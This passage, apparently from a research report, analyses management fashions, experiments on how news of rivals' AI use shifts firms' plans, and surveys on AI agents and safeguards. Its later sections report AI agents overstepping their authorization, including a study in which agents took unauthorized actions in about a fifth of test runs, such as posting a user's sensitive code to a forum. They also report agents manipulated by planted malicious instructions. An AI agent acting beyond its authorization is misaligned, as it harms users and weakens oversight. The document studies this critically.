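TQM may have raised profitability, but the estimated gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It was about 17% of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ from one another. With only 100 companies, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 20% of a standard deviation to a gain of about 55%. The data are therefore consistent with no gain in profitability, or with one as large as the gain in reputation, which was 40% of a standard deviation.

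Comparing companies also misses any benefit that they all share. Staw and Epstein cite research by Cole, who credits TQM with a clear rise in the quality of American products and a narrower gap with Japanese ones. If every carmaker halves its defects, drivers get better cars, but no carmaker gains an advantage over the others. The comparison would also miss a gain in one factory if the gain was too small to affect a large corporation's profits.

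The people who rated the companies gave those that followed management fashions higher marks for innovation and management, but not for financial soundness or long-term investment value. Staw and Epstein suggest that people are more easily misled about qualities they cannot check. But the raters were right about the finances, and they may also have been right that some of these companies were better managed in ways that did not show up in profits.

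### What fashion did for the chief executive

The chief executives in Staw and Epstein's sample earned an average of about $2.2 million in salary and bonus in 1995. Those whose companies were more closely associated with popular management techniques in the press were paid more, even after allowing for company size, profitability and board makeup. Profitability itself had little or no effect on salary and bonus. The effect of press coverage remained after Staw and Epstein accounted for the company's reputation, so boards were not simply paying for a better public image.

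Chief executives' long-term pay, such as stock options and payments for meeting performance targets, did not rise with their companies' use of popular management techniques. It averaged $2.6 million, more than half of a typical pay package. A board that wanted to reduce the incentive to follow fashions could therefore make more of the chief executive's pay long-term.

Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, found similar rewards for fashionable technology. Wang studied 109 Fortune 500 companies that reported their technology budgets in an annual survey between 1994 and 2003. The eight technologies and related practices included ERP, e-commerce and software for managing customer relationships. Because companies reported what they planned to spend, Wang could compare those that invested in a technology with those that only appeared in articles about it.

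| | 1% more press mentions alongside a fashionable technology | $1 million more invested in fashionable technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation in the next year | 0.52% higher | 0.66 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus in the next year | 0.27% higher | $45,000 higher |
| Company performance | No difference | Worse in the next year, better by the third |

Press mentions linking a company to a technology improved its reputation even if it was not investing in the technology at the time. Consultants, suppliers and journalists can therefore give a company some credit for a technology before it has spent anything on it.

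The effects on reputation are too large to take literally. At 0.66 points per $1 million, a typical $15 million ERP project would add almost ten points, more than the whole scale. A company with a score of 6.7 could reach about 9.6 by doubling its press mentions. The direction of these results is more believable than their size, especially since Staw and Epstein found the same direction with different companies and techniques. But both studies share the weakness of relying on *Fortune*'s ratings.

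The $45,000 figure is more plausible, at least for small investments. It means the chief executive's pay rose by about 4.5 cents for every extra dollar the company spent, regardless of how the company performed.

### Was the early loss a cost of learning?

Performance may have dropped after companies invested because they paid for software and training before their staff had learned to use the new technology and could work faster. Wang favors this explanation, and it fits the finding that ERP users waited an average of 31 months for benefits to begin. It also fits the fact that most of the technologies later became a normal part of companies' operations, whereas many companies abandoned quality circles and TQM.

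But a company can end its quality circles by canceling some meetings, whereas ERP is so hard to remove that a company may keep it even if it disappoints. The better performance in the third year is therefore stronger evidence that the technologies helped than the fact that companies kept them.

Even that improvement may not cover the earlier losses. Suppose a technology lowers a company's profits by $3 million in the first year and $1 million in the second, then raises them by $1 million in every later year. Performance improves by the third year, but the company breaks even only at the end of the sixth. If it replaces the technology after four years, it has lost $2 million. Wang's results show when performance improved, but not whether the typical investment paid for itself.

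### A reward that expires

The chief executives in Staw and Epstein's sample had been in the job for an average of 7.7 years, which does not fit well with the idea that executives collect the reward for adopting a fashionable practice and leave the poor results to their successors. In Wang's data, boards paid executives more in the same year that performance dropped. The boards may have been rewarding an investment that they correctly expected to succeed, or they may have been impressed by how it looked.

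Delay is a more serious problem for companies that want to be careful. Wang found that companies gained no reputation from technologies whose popularity had already peaked. A company that spends an extra year on testing may get a better system but adopt it too late to win the admiration of investors and peers.

If the same is true of AI agents, companies are rewarded more for launching early with weak safeguards than for launching later with strong ones. For example, a refund limit that outsiders cannot see would not improve a shop's reputation, and building it could delay the announcement.

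This is an inference, because neither study measured tests, limits or monitoring. Staw and Epstein also could not tell whether executives followed fashions to earn the rewards or received the rewards incidentally. To find out, a researcher could compare companies that pay their chief executives mainly through annual bonuses with similar companies that rely on long-term pay. If the prospect of rewards causes haste, the companies that rely on bonuses should launch agents sooner and with fewer safeguards.

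### Early and late hospitals

Hospitals also adopted TQM. *Customization Or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined surveys and records from more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters customized the program to become more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard form that other hospitals were already using, and gained legitimacy from it. For instance, an early adopter that often made medication errors at shift changes might have built its program around handovers, while a late adopter might have set up the usual committees and training courses whatever its own problems were.

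Early adopters of ERP also gained more than later ones, possibly because their advantage disappeared once competitors had the software too. That explanation fits hospitals less well, since a hospital that makes fewer medication errors still benefits after other hospitals do the same. The difference between early and late adopters among hospitals is therefore more likely to come from how they used TQM, or from the kind of hospital that adopts early.

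Early adopters may have already been better managed, and so would have done well with almost any program. Late adopters may have had fewer problems that TQM could solve, so adopting the standard version was a sensible way to save effort. The comparison does not rule out either possibility.

Relationships with other hospitals seem to have had opposite effects on early and late adopters of TQM. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Customization or conformity*, Westphal and colleagues predicted that early adopters with more TQM hospitals among their partners would depart further from the standard form, while late adopters with more such partners would follow it more closely. They also predicted that hospitals closer to the standard would have more legitimacy but less efficiency. The summary reports strong support for their overall theory. Early adopters may have asked their partners how to make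 the program work, while late adopters may have asked what a standard program looked like.

The hospitals' gain in legitimacy partly reflects regulation. Staw and Epstein point out that Westphal and colleagues measured legitimacy by a national accreditation organization's ratings, and that hospitals face severe penalties if they don't satisfy such organizations. A late adopter may have copied the standard program because it expected inspectors to look for it, rather than because other hospitals had impressed it.

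### Analysts who followed other analysts

Companies rarely record what they expected from a new practice, so their disappointment is hard to measure. Stock analysts leave a clearer record because they choose which companies to cover, publish forecasts of those companies' profits, and sometimes stop covering them. Rao, Greve and Davis (2001) used these decisions to study imitation among analysts covering companies listed on NASDAQ. The sample contained 1,442 companies, according to *Analysts, astrologers and lemmings* (2008), a blog post about the research.

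Analysts were more likely to start covering a company if other analysts had recently done so. Those who followed others were especially prone to overestimate the company's future profits, and were later more likely to stop covering it. Rao and colleagues describe this as a cycle of imitation, disappointment and abandonment, and conclude that practices that spread by imitation are likely to be fragile.

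The analysts who followed others were overoptimistic, whereas followers in the simplest cascade model are sometimes wrong but not overoptimistic on average. This may be because the analysts treated each colleague's decision as independent evidence.

Exciting news about a company could instead have attracted several analysts at once and made them all too hopeful, without any of them copying the others. Some may also have had a reason to flatter the company. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) explains that analysts often worked for banks that wanted the same companies as clients, and feared losing access to executives if they told investors to sell. When a stock did very badly, they often quietly stopped covering it.

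Analysts sometimes stopped covering a company because they did not want to publish a "sell" recommendation. Dropped coverage is therefore a better sign of disappointment than it first appears, though an analyst may also drop a company for unrelated reasons, such as a change of job. As a result, the analysts' bad news also reached investors less clearly than their good news had.

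## Experiments that told firms how many rivals use AI

The stock analysts who followed one another may have been copying, or they may all have heard the same exciting news. The growth curves for outsourcing contracts are ambiguous in the same way. Two teams of economists avoided this problem by telling randomly chosen firms how many of their rivals had adopted a technology and telling other firms nothing.

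Firms that think their rivals are adopting AI differ in other ways from firms that don't. They may be larger, employ better engineers or get more visits from salespeople, and any of these could make them keener on AI. The experiments choose at random which firms learn how many rivals use AI, which provides a comparison group that a diffusion curve lacks. Firms with these other traits end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and a cut in the price of AI affects both groups alike. If the informed firms then plan to use more AI than the others, and the difference is too large to be chance, the information caused it.

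Both teams were looking for strategic complementarity, in which one firm's adoption raises another firm's gain from adopting. For example, a firm has more to gain from working AI agents if it would lose customers to a rival that had them when it did not. The economists also use the term for learning, where a rival's adoption changes only what a firm believes it would gain.

### The Bank of Italy's survey

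*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. In early 2025, about 3,000 firms estimated what share of similar companies used robots or AI. The researchers then showed half of them the share for their own sector and size, calculated from the previous year's survey. It was 59% for larger metal and engineering firms, for example, and 16% for small textile and clothing firms. All the firms then forecast their rivals' adoption in 2027 and stated their own plans.

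Among firms that received no information, 93% had guessed too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points short. The researchers used only these firms for the figures because most respondents filled in the form themselves and could go back to change an answer. Some informed firms had evidently done so, since suspiciously many of their "guesses" matched the true figure. For the rest of the analysis, the researchers replaced every firm's guess with a prediction based on its characteristics, which made the results less precise.

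| Technology | Uninformed firms planning to use it by 2027 | Difference among informed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 38% | +6.7 points |
| Predictive AI | 48% | +2.1 points |
| Generative AI | 52% | −0.2 points |

Only the difference for robots is statistically significant. The results for AI are too imprecise to rule out an effect, since the 90% confidence interval for predictive AI extends to 7.4 points, above the estimate for robots. But the information probably affected plans to use AI less than plans to use robots. Among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most, plans to use robots rose by 11.2 points, while plans for either kind of AI rose by less than two.

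Cullen and colleagues suggest that there was less room for an increase because so many firms already planned to use AI. They also point out that most firms using AI were still experimenting with it, so keeping up with rivals may have seemed less urgent. The wording of the message may also have contributed, because it gave one figure for robots and AI combined, and a manufacturer that read "59%" may have pictured robots.

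Among the uninformed firms, those that expected more adoption by rivals were more likely to plan to use all three technologies. That correlation alone might have led a researcher to conclude that firms were copying each other's use of both AI and robots, but the experiment supports this only for robots.

Another comparison suggests that many firms had other reasons for wanting AI. On average, uninformed firms expected only 19% of their rivals to be using robots or AI by 2027, yet about half of these firms planned to use AI themselves. Managers may have exaggerated their plans, and a few prominent rivals can worry a firm more than many lesser ones. Still, a belief that everyone else would use AI can't explain most of these firms' plans.

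### The European Central Bank's survey

*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment about AI alone, run in late 2025. It was part of a European Central Bank survey and covered 3,316 firms in 12 countries. Executives estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. Half of them then heard both actual figures. The two groups' first guesses were almost identical, so edited answers do not seem to have been a problem this time.

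On average, firms underestimated domestic investment by 14 points and foreign investment by 7. The "actual" figures came from an earlier round of the survey, which averaged 56 firms for each combination of country, sector and size, and some were unreliable because they were based on far fewer. The figure for larger Greek construction firms, for example, was 0%, based on three replies. Such small samples make some firms look mistaken when they were not, but they do not easily explain why most of the errors were in the same direction.

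Informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next 12 months into AI, compared with 8.33% in the control group. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, the difference is €18,000.

Firms that already used AI seem to account for most of the increase in planned AI spending. Learning how many rivals used AI had no clear effect on whether a firm planned to invest in it at all, or on the plans of firms that were not yet using it.

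### How the researchers estimated the 0.57

The difference of 1.8 points shows that the message changed firms' plans, but every informed firm heard two figures, one domestic and one foreign. To separate their effects, Baumann and colleagues used differences in how far off firms' guesses had been. A firm that had guessed 20 points too low, for example, learned more from the domestic figure than a firm that already knew it. The researchers had registered this approach in advance, in *Innovation Across Borders*, so they are less likely to have chosen it because it gave a striking result.

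The table compares informed firms with uninformed firms that had made the same mistake. Each number is the change, in percentage points, for each point by which a firm underestimated adoption.

| What changed | Per point of domestic underestimate | Per point of foreign underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected domestic adoption | +0.259 | +0.154 |
| Expected foreign adoption | +0.036 | +0.434 |
| Share of own investment planned for AI | +0.140 | −0.009 |

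Suppose a firm thought that 10% of its domestic peers had invested in AI when the true figure was 30%, and was right about foreign firms. Learning the true figure raises the domestic adoption it expects over the next year by 20 × 0.259 = 5.2 percentage points, and the share of its own investment it plans to put into AI by 20 × 0.140 = 2.8 points. That is 0.54 points of planned investment for each additional point of expected domestic adoption.

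The final estimate is slightly different because news about domestic firms also changes what a firm expects of foreign ones, and vice versa. Let *d* be the effect of one more point of expected domestic adoption on the firm's planned AI share, and *f* the effect of one more point of expected foreign adoption. The numbers in the table then give two equations:

0.259*d* + 0.036*f* = 0.140

0.154*d* + 0.434*f* = −0.009

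The solution is *d* = 0.57 and *f* = −0.22. Only the domestic effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.24 to 0.90. Economists call this method two-stage least squares.

The 0.57 means that a firm plans to move another 5.7% of its investment budget into AI if it expects ten more of every hundred domestic peers to invest any amount in AI. That is a large response, since the average firm in the control group planned to spend 8.33% of its budget on AI.

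The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A cruder calculation, dividing the whole 1.8-point rise in planned investment by the 4.3-point rise in expected domestic adoption, gives 0.42. The estimate of 0.57 is higher because it assumes that the foreign figure reduced planned investment, which may not be true.

The method also assumes that firms with large and small errors don't differ in any other way that affects their response to the message. But service firms made up 49% of the half that underestimated domestic adoption the most, and 30% of the other half. If service firms react more strongly to any news about AI, some of the estimated effect of learning about rivals is due to that stronger reaction. Adjusting for country, sector and size barely changes the result, but this adjustment corrects for differences in how much firms invest, not in how strongly they react to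 news.

### Learning, rivalry or legitimacy?

Firms' stronger response to domestic peers could reflect rivalry, because most firms compete mainly with others in their own country. It could also reflect learning. A Portuguese builder may learn more from other Portuguese builders, who have similar customers and work in the same language under the same laws. But much of the software is the same everywhere, so if firms mainly wanted to know whether AI works, they should have responded at least somewhat to the example of similar firms in Germany.

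Baumann and colleagues offer tentative evidence for rivalry. They estimate that the domestic effect is 0.80 in markets with many competing firms and 0.42 in markets that a few firms dominate, but they warn that the first figure is unreliable. For each point by which firms had underestimated domestic AI use, the information raised planned AI investment by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.144 points in the more competitive markets and 0.135 points in the others. The estimate is higher in competitive markets largely because firms there changed their expectations less, and the researchers divided the effect on investment by that smaller change.

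The Italian results don't clearly support rivalry as the explanation either. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* suggests that fear of falling behind was a strong motive for spending on robots. But the estimated effect was larger in markets that a few firms dominate and among firms with high markups, where competition should be weaker. It was also larger among firms with small market shares, which fits the rivalry explanation. All these differences could be due to chance.

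In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave German firms information about AI's productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption, which looks like rivalry. Firms not yet using AI became more optimistic about their own business. That fits learning better than rivalry, since a firm that discovers it is behind its rivals would normally be more worried.

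None of these experiments tested whether firms adopt AI to gain legitimacy, which could also make them respond more strongly to domestic peers. A firm's banks, customers and regulators are mostly in its own country and compare it with other firms there. A researcher could test this motive by telling some firms about rivals that advertise their AI, and others about rivals that use it just as much but only in the back office. If firms mainly want to look modern, the first message should have the larger effect. Asking executives about their motives would be simpler, but few are likely to admit that they want AI for appearances.

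Explanations are easier to get from simulated firms than from real ones, but they are weak evidence about real firms. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to make decisions for 300 invented firms, mainly to find out whether insurance would encourage AI adoption. The researchers told the firms about their peers' adoption and built both cascade pressure and sensitivity to peers into the design, so a simulated firm that cites its rivals' adoption is doing what it was set up to do. They ran the comparison only three times, with the same language model.

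### From stated plans to agents with authority

Executives don't have to carry out the plans they state in a survey, so one who has just heard that similar firms are ahead may name a higher figure to avoid looking backward. Cullen and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain their result, because a wish to look up to date should have raised stated plans for AI as well as for robots. The European Central Bank's experiment asked only about AI, so its result can't be checked this way.

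Some evidence suggests that firms act on what they learn. Menkhoff tracked the German firms and found that the shifts in belief made AI adoption more likely a year later in firms where the respondent had a lot of decision-making authority. The Italian researchers also planned to ask some of their firms about actual AI adoption after a year, according to the study's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*.

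Even if firms carry out their plans, spending on AI is a poor measure of how much authority they give it. The European survey's definition of AI includes text mining, image recognition and chatbots, but does not mention agents. The firm with an extra €18,000 could buy chatbot licenses or connect an agent to its payment system. It could also spend it on testing and monitoring an agent it already has, which would make its adoption less premature. The experiments support the idea that firms respond to one another, but provide no evidence that this leads them to skip safeguards.

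The extra investment may also have been a good decision. Most firms had underestimated how many of their rivals used AI, so they felt less pressure to imitate them than they would have with accurate figures. Both teams think such underestimates may cause firms to invest too little in advanced technology, and they suggest that governments publicize how many firms have adopted it. Whether that would help depends on whether the earlier adopters were right to adopt, which a count of adopters does not show.

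Firms seldom hear accurate averages in ordinary business. They are more likely to hear about a competitor's launch, and a run of such announcements could lead them to overestimate how many rivals have adopted a technology. The European results suggest that firms that overestimate would plan to spend less if they saw accurate figures, although few firms in the survey had guessed too high. Both surveys date from 2025, when most firms underestimated their rivals' adoption. Executives may since have come to overestimate how widely their rivals use agents, in which case imitation could now be making firms adopt agents too quickly.

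## What company surveys of 2025 and 2026 show about agents and safeguards

The experiments measured how news about rivals changed firms' spending plans, but not what firms let AI do. In other surveys, managers have answered questions about what their firms let AI do and what controls they use. Many of the answers are alarming, but most of the surveys about controls come from companies that sell controls or advice on them. Government statisticians don't have that commercial interest, but they mostly ask about AI in general.

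### Why counts of AI use range from 18% to 78%

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put the figure at 78% in November 2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks the figures differ mainly because of whom each survey counts. The Census Bureau's headline figure gives every firm the same weight, and about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. The Atlanta survey weights firms by employment, so a company with 5,000 workers counts as much as a thousand five-person shops. Large companies use AI more, so this weighting raises the Atlanta figure.

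Weighting explains less than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also weighted the Census answers by employment and got 32%.

| Who answered | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census) | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| US businesses (Census) | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| US executives (Atlanta Fed) | Firms that have adopted AI, weighted by employment | 78% |
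| US workers | Workers using generative AI in their jobs | 41% |

Weighting therefore closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys of firms. Much of the rest may come from differences in who answers and what they count as use. Allen notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, and that about a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses it. Bonney and colleagues report that only around 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau approached replied, although that still produced about 117,000 responses.

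Small changes in wording also affect survey results. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use in any business function, so a factory that uses AI only to write job advertisements can now answer yes. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points with the new question, from about 5% to 12%.

British figures differ in the same way. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, while a survey of executives found 71%. Only 10% of the firms using AI in the ONS survey said they used it extensively.

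### How many firms use agents

Far fewer firms use agents than use AI of any kind. In early 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 firms. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* reports that 16% used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all firms. Few of the managers interviewed afterward knew the term "agentic AI", so some firms may have had agents without realizing it.

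*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the consultancy McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, so ordinary chatbots did not count. Only about 12% of respondents reported even the most common uses, such as IT.

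The year between the two surveys and the size of the organizations each explain part of the difference. Neither survey measures how much authority the agents have. A company whose agents search documents for 10,000 employees is scaling agents, though the agents may have no power to change anything.

### How much authority managers report

Two surveys from late 2026 measured more directly how much authority companies give AI. The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, across seven sectors and several continents. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or could complete whole processes without human approval.

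The figure varied little with the kind of AI, from 59% for chatbots and virtual agents to 56% for robotic process automation and 54% for generative tools that write text or code. Process automation is often ordinary software that follows a fixed script, and companies have let it run unattended for years. An unreviewed text generator may produce bad text, but it can't take money out of an account. Since managers gave nearly the same answer for such different systems, they were probably describing a general attitude to supervision, so the survey doesn't show that half of large companies have agents with wide authority.

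The accounting and consulting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

At least 35% of these organizations therefore gave agents important decisions without having all three capabilities across most of their agents. Some of them may still have had safeguards that were well matched to their agents' authority. For example, a company with excellent controls on the one agent that approves payments and none on twenty that summarize meetings would fall outside the 6%. To identify premature adoption, a survey has to measure the authority and the safeguards of the same agent.

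### Whether safeguards lag behind

The September 2026 *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these companies, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. Of the 91% that were testing or using agents, about half had not updated their rules to cover them.

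The survey's most direct evidence of haste is that 47% acknowledged bypassing governance. Neely says they did so at some point to meet a deployment deadline, while Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, says they did so to deploy AI faster. Either description could cover a single skipped form for a harmless chatbot or the launch of an untested payment agent. It still matters that nearly half of these executives admitted it, because it reflects badly on their companies. Even if EY chose its 202 respondents at random, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

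In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of decision-makers said their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Few managers would deny that their controls could be improved, so this is weak evidence that the controls are inadequate. Some may have meant that approval should be quicker, since 87% also wanted faster authorization to stay competitive. About 79% of all respondents wanted authorization that was both faster and more effective.

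Among companies that had introduced or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. A comparison with companies that had moved slowly would show how much of this came from speed. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, but names no sponsor for the survey.

The highest-profile figure about misbehaving agents comes from a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) published in August 2026. It covered 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. The main result is the title of Mascellino (2026), *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. TechInformed describes this as an agent acting outside its intended scope or authorized access, and divides the 65%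 into 29% that reported measurable impact and 36% that caught the problem before it did material damage.

The 65% is a share of companies, so it is weak evidence of how often any one agent misbehaves. If a company runs 50 agents and each has a 2% chance of overstepping during the year, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%. The 65% could also be too low, because some respondents who reported no incident were in a poor position to know. Only 1% were unsure whether an agent had overstepped, although 47% lacked a reliable list of their agents and 46% could not easily reconstruct what a given agent had done in the past month.

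EMA's questions about specific controls are better evidence of a gap. Only 33% of the organizations gave agents just the access they needed (least privilege), yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have too much access. Only 32% could automatically detect and contain an overstepping agent within minutes, while 55% needed hours and human intervention. About 30% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and many left behind working credentials. A company has no reason to let an abandoned agent keep its access, even if it is strongly convinced of agents' value.

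### What a survey paid for by a seller of controls can show

Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned EMA's survey. Cequence's announcement, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, describes organizations without least privilege as running on broad standing permissions. It counts organizations that review permissions periodically in this group, though periodic review may be adequate for an agent that only reads a product catalog.

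Such a sponsor doesn't have to invent anything to get a worrying result. It can choose what to ask, how serious a problem must be to count, and which answers to put in the headline. Token Security, for example, financed a survey of agents by the Cloud Security Alliance and helped write its questionnaire. The share of organizations reporting trouble in 2026 depended heavily on what counted as trouble:

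| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | An agent overstepped, with measurable impact | 29% |
| EY, September | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| EMA for Cequence | An agent overstepped, with or without impact | 65% |
| Economist Enterprise, supported by Rubrik | A disruptive incident involving an agent | 98% |
| EY and Oxford Economics | An agent problem or near miss that needed intervention | 99% |

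The 98% comes from Economist Enterprise (2026), which surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers with support from Rubrik, a data security company. The 99% comes from EY's announcement of its survey with Oxford Economics, which asked about the past year. When almost every organization answers yes, the question can't distinguish careful organizations from careless ones.

A change of wording can even reverse a finding. In a March poll by EY (2026), 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive AI vetting". In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% named strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, and only 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. The two surveys had different respondents, but they also offered different choices. Exhaustive vetting would be a poor use of time for most software, so a sensible manager could put speed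 ahead of it and still insist on basic limits.

Sellers of controls also publish evidence that companies are being careful. 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption* reports a survey by Apono, which sells access controls, in which 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, narrowed them or added reviews. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites two more surveys. In IBM's, 77% of technology executives said AI adoption had outpaced governance. In one by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. A company can easily have both problems if it reviews official projects slowly and doesn't review the agents that staff set up themselves. Either problem also gives it a reason to buy the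 kinds of products that Apono and OneTrust sell.

A sponsored survey can show that some large companies admit to lacking a specific control, such as a list of their agents. Such admissions are especially useful when the question is factual and the answer embarrassing. The survey can't show how common the problem is among companies in general, because its sample is small and usually limited to people whose job is to manage such risks. It also can't show that the missing control caused an incident, or that the company lacked the control because it was copying rivals. Trust in agents was falling when the autumn 2026 surveys were published, which may have made managers more willing to admit problems.

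### Agents that exceed their instructions in tests

In an October 2026 study, researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina watched agents work instead of asking managers about them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions into 286 tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what would count as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the fix, but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

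The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A language model judged the runs. A human checked 100 of them for unauthorized actions and agreed with the model on 97.

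Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That rate holds for the study's tasks, but they were based on known failures, unlike most people's requests, so it probably overstates how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The study could also have missed some oversteps, because it looked only for unauthorized actions specified in advance. Its tasks were short, so it provides little evidence about agents that work for hours.

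Comparisons within the study are more useful to a company than the overall rate:

- More reasoning made no difference overall. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings, by 23.5% to 17.6% in matched tasks. A company that tests only for attacks would miss much of the problem.
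- Among runs in which agents finished the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, so a high completion rate is no sign of obedience.
- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, or cautious agents may simply ask more.

The harness also affected how often agents overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's harness and 18.9% with Anthropic's. A company that copies a competitor's choice of model but uses a different harness may therefore get an agent that oversteps more often than the competitor's.

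The researchers left the unauthorized actions technically possible to see whether instructions alone would stop the agents. A company could have prevented an agent from publishing the code by not giving it access to post on a forum. The result makes EMA's finding on least privilege more worrying, because two-thirds of those organizations were relying on their agents' judgment more than they needed to.

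### Fear of falling behind

In 2025 IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and nearly two-thirds acknowledged that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. But the statement covers technology in general, so an executive could agree with it because of an early purchase of cloud storage. It also concerns spending rather than how much authority firms give to agents. A firm that doesn't yet understand an agent's value can sensibly pay for a small pilot, provided it also limits the agent's authority.

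"Falling behind" could also mean losing ground to rivals, losing legitimacy, or missing what other firms have learned, and each problem has a different remedy. Better evidence about agents would help a firm that copies others to learn from them, but would do little for one that copies them to look modern.

A 2025 *Financial Times* analysis of filings by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, found plenty of enthusiasm for AI but few clear accounts of how it was improving their businesses. Meyer and Rowan would expect this of companies seeking legitimacy. But a company that has achieved large savings has good reason not to tell competitors how, so vague filings are weak evidence that the benefits are missing.

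British firms gave different reasons for adopting AI in a survey than in interviews. In DSIT's survey, 65% of firms using or planning to use AI said they wanted more efficiency or productivity. In longer interviews, many adopters said they mainly wanted to stay competitive. They thought most businesses already used AI, but only 16% did. "Everyone seems to be using it and everyone is talking about it," said someone at a very small transport firm.

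In the Italian and European experiments, by contrast, most firms underestimated their rivals' use of AI. The experiments asked what percentage of similar firms used it, while the British interviewees had mostly volunteered a general impression. A manager can feel that everyone is using AI and still guess 20% when asked for a number, so a survey that asks for percentages may not detect the considerable pressure such a manager may feel.

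The reasons firms give for adopting AI may also be a poor guide to the results. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries.

### Other explanations for the gap

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it. That share was about the same as a year earlier, even though large organizations had greatly expanded their use of agents. The 6% that reported the largest gains were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions. So the companies with the best reason to use agents seem to take more care, which suggests real gains explain adoption better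 than they explain missing safeguards.

Better models alone also don't explain why large organizations moved ahead while smaller ones stayed at 22%, since both could buy the same models. Large organizations may have had more engineers to put the models to use, more money, or more pressure from investors.

Among the 59 British firms in DSIT's survey that used agentic AI, 65% had bought it ready-made, so their agents may have started with the supplier's default permissions. Sellers also have an interest in telling customers that their competitors are adopting agents. A survey reporting that 46% of large organizations are scaling agents conveys that message regardless of its other findings. In such cases, as when IBM could cite Kodak, selling and imitation are hard to separate.

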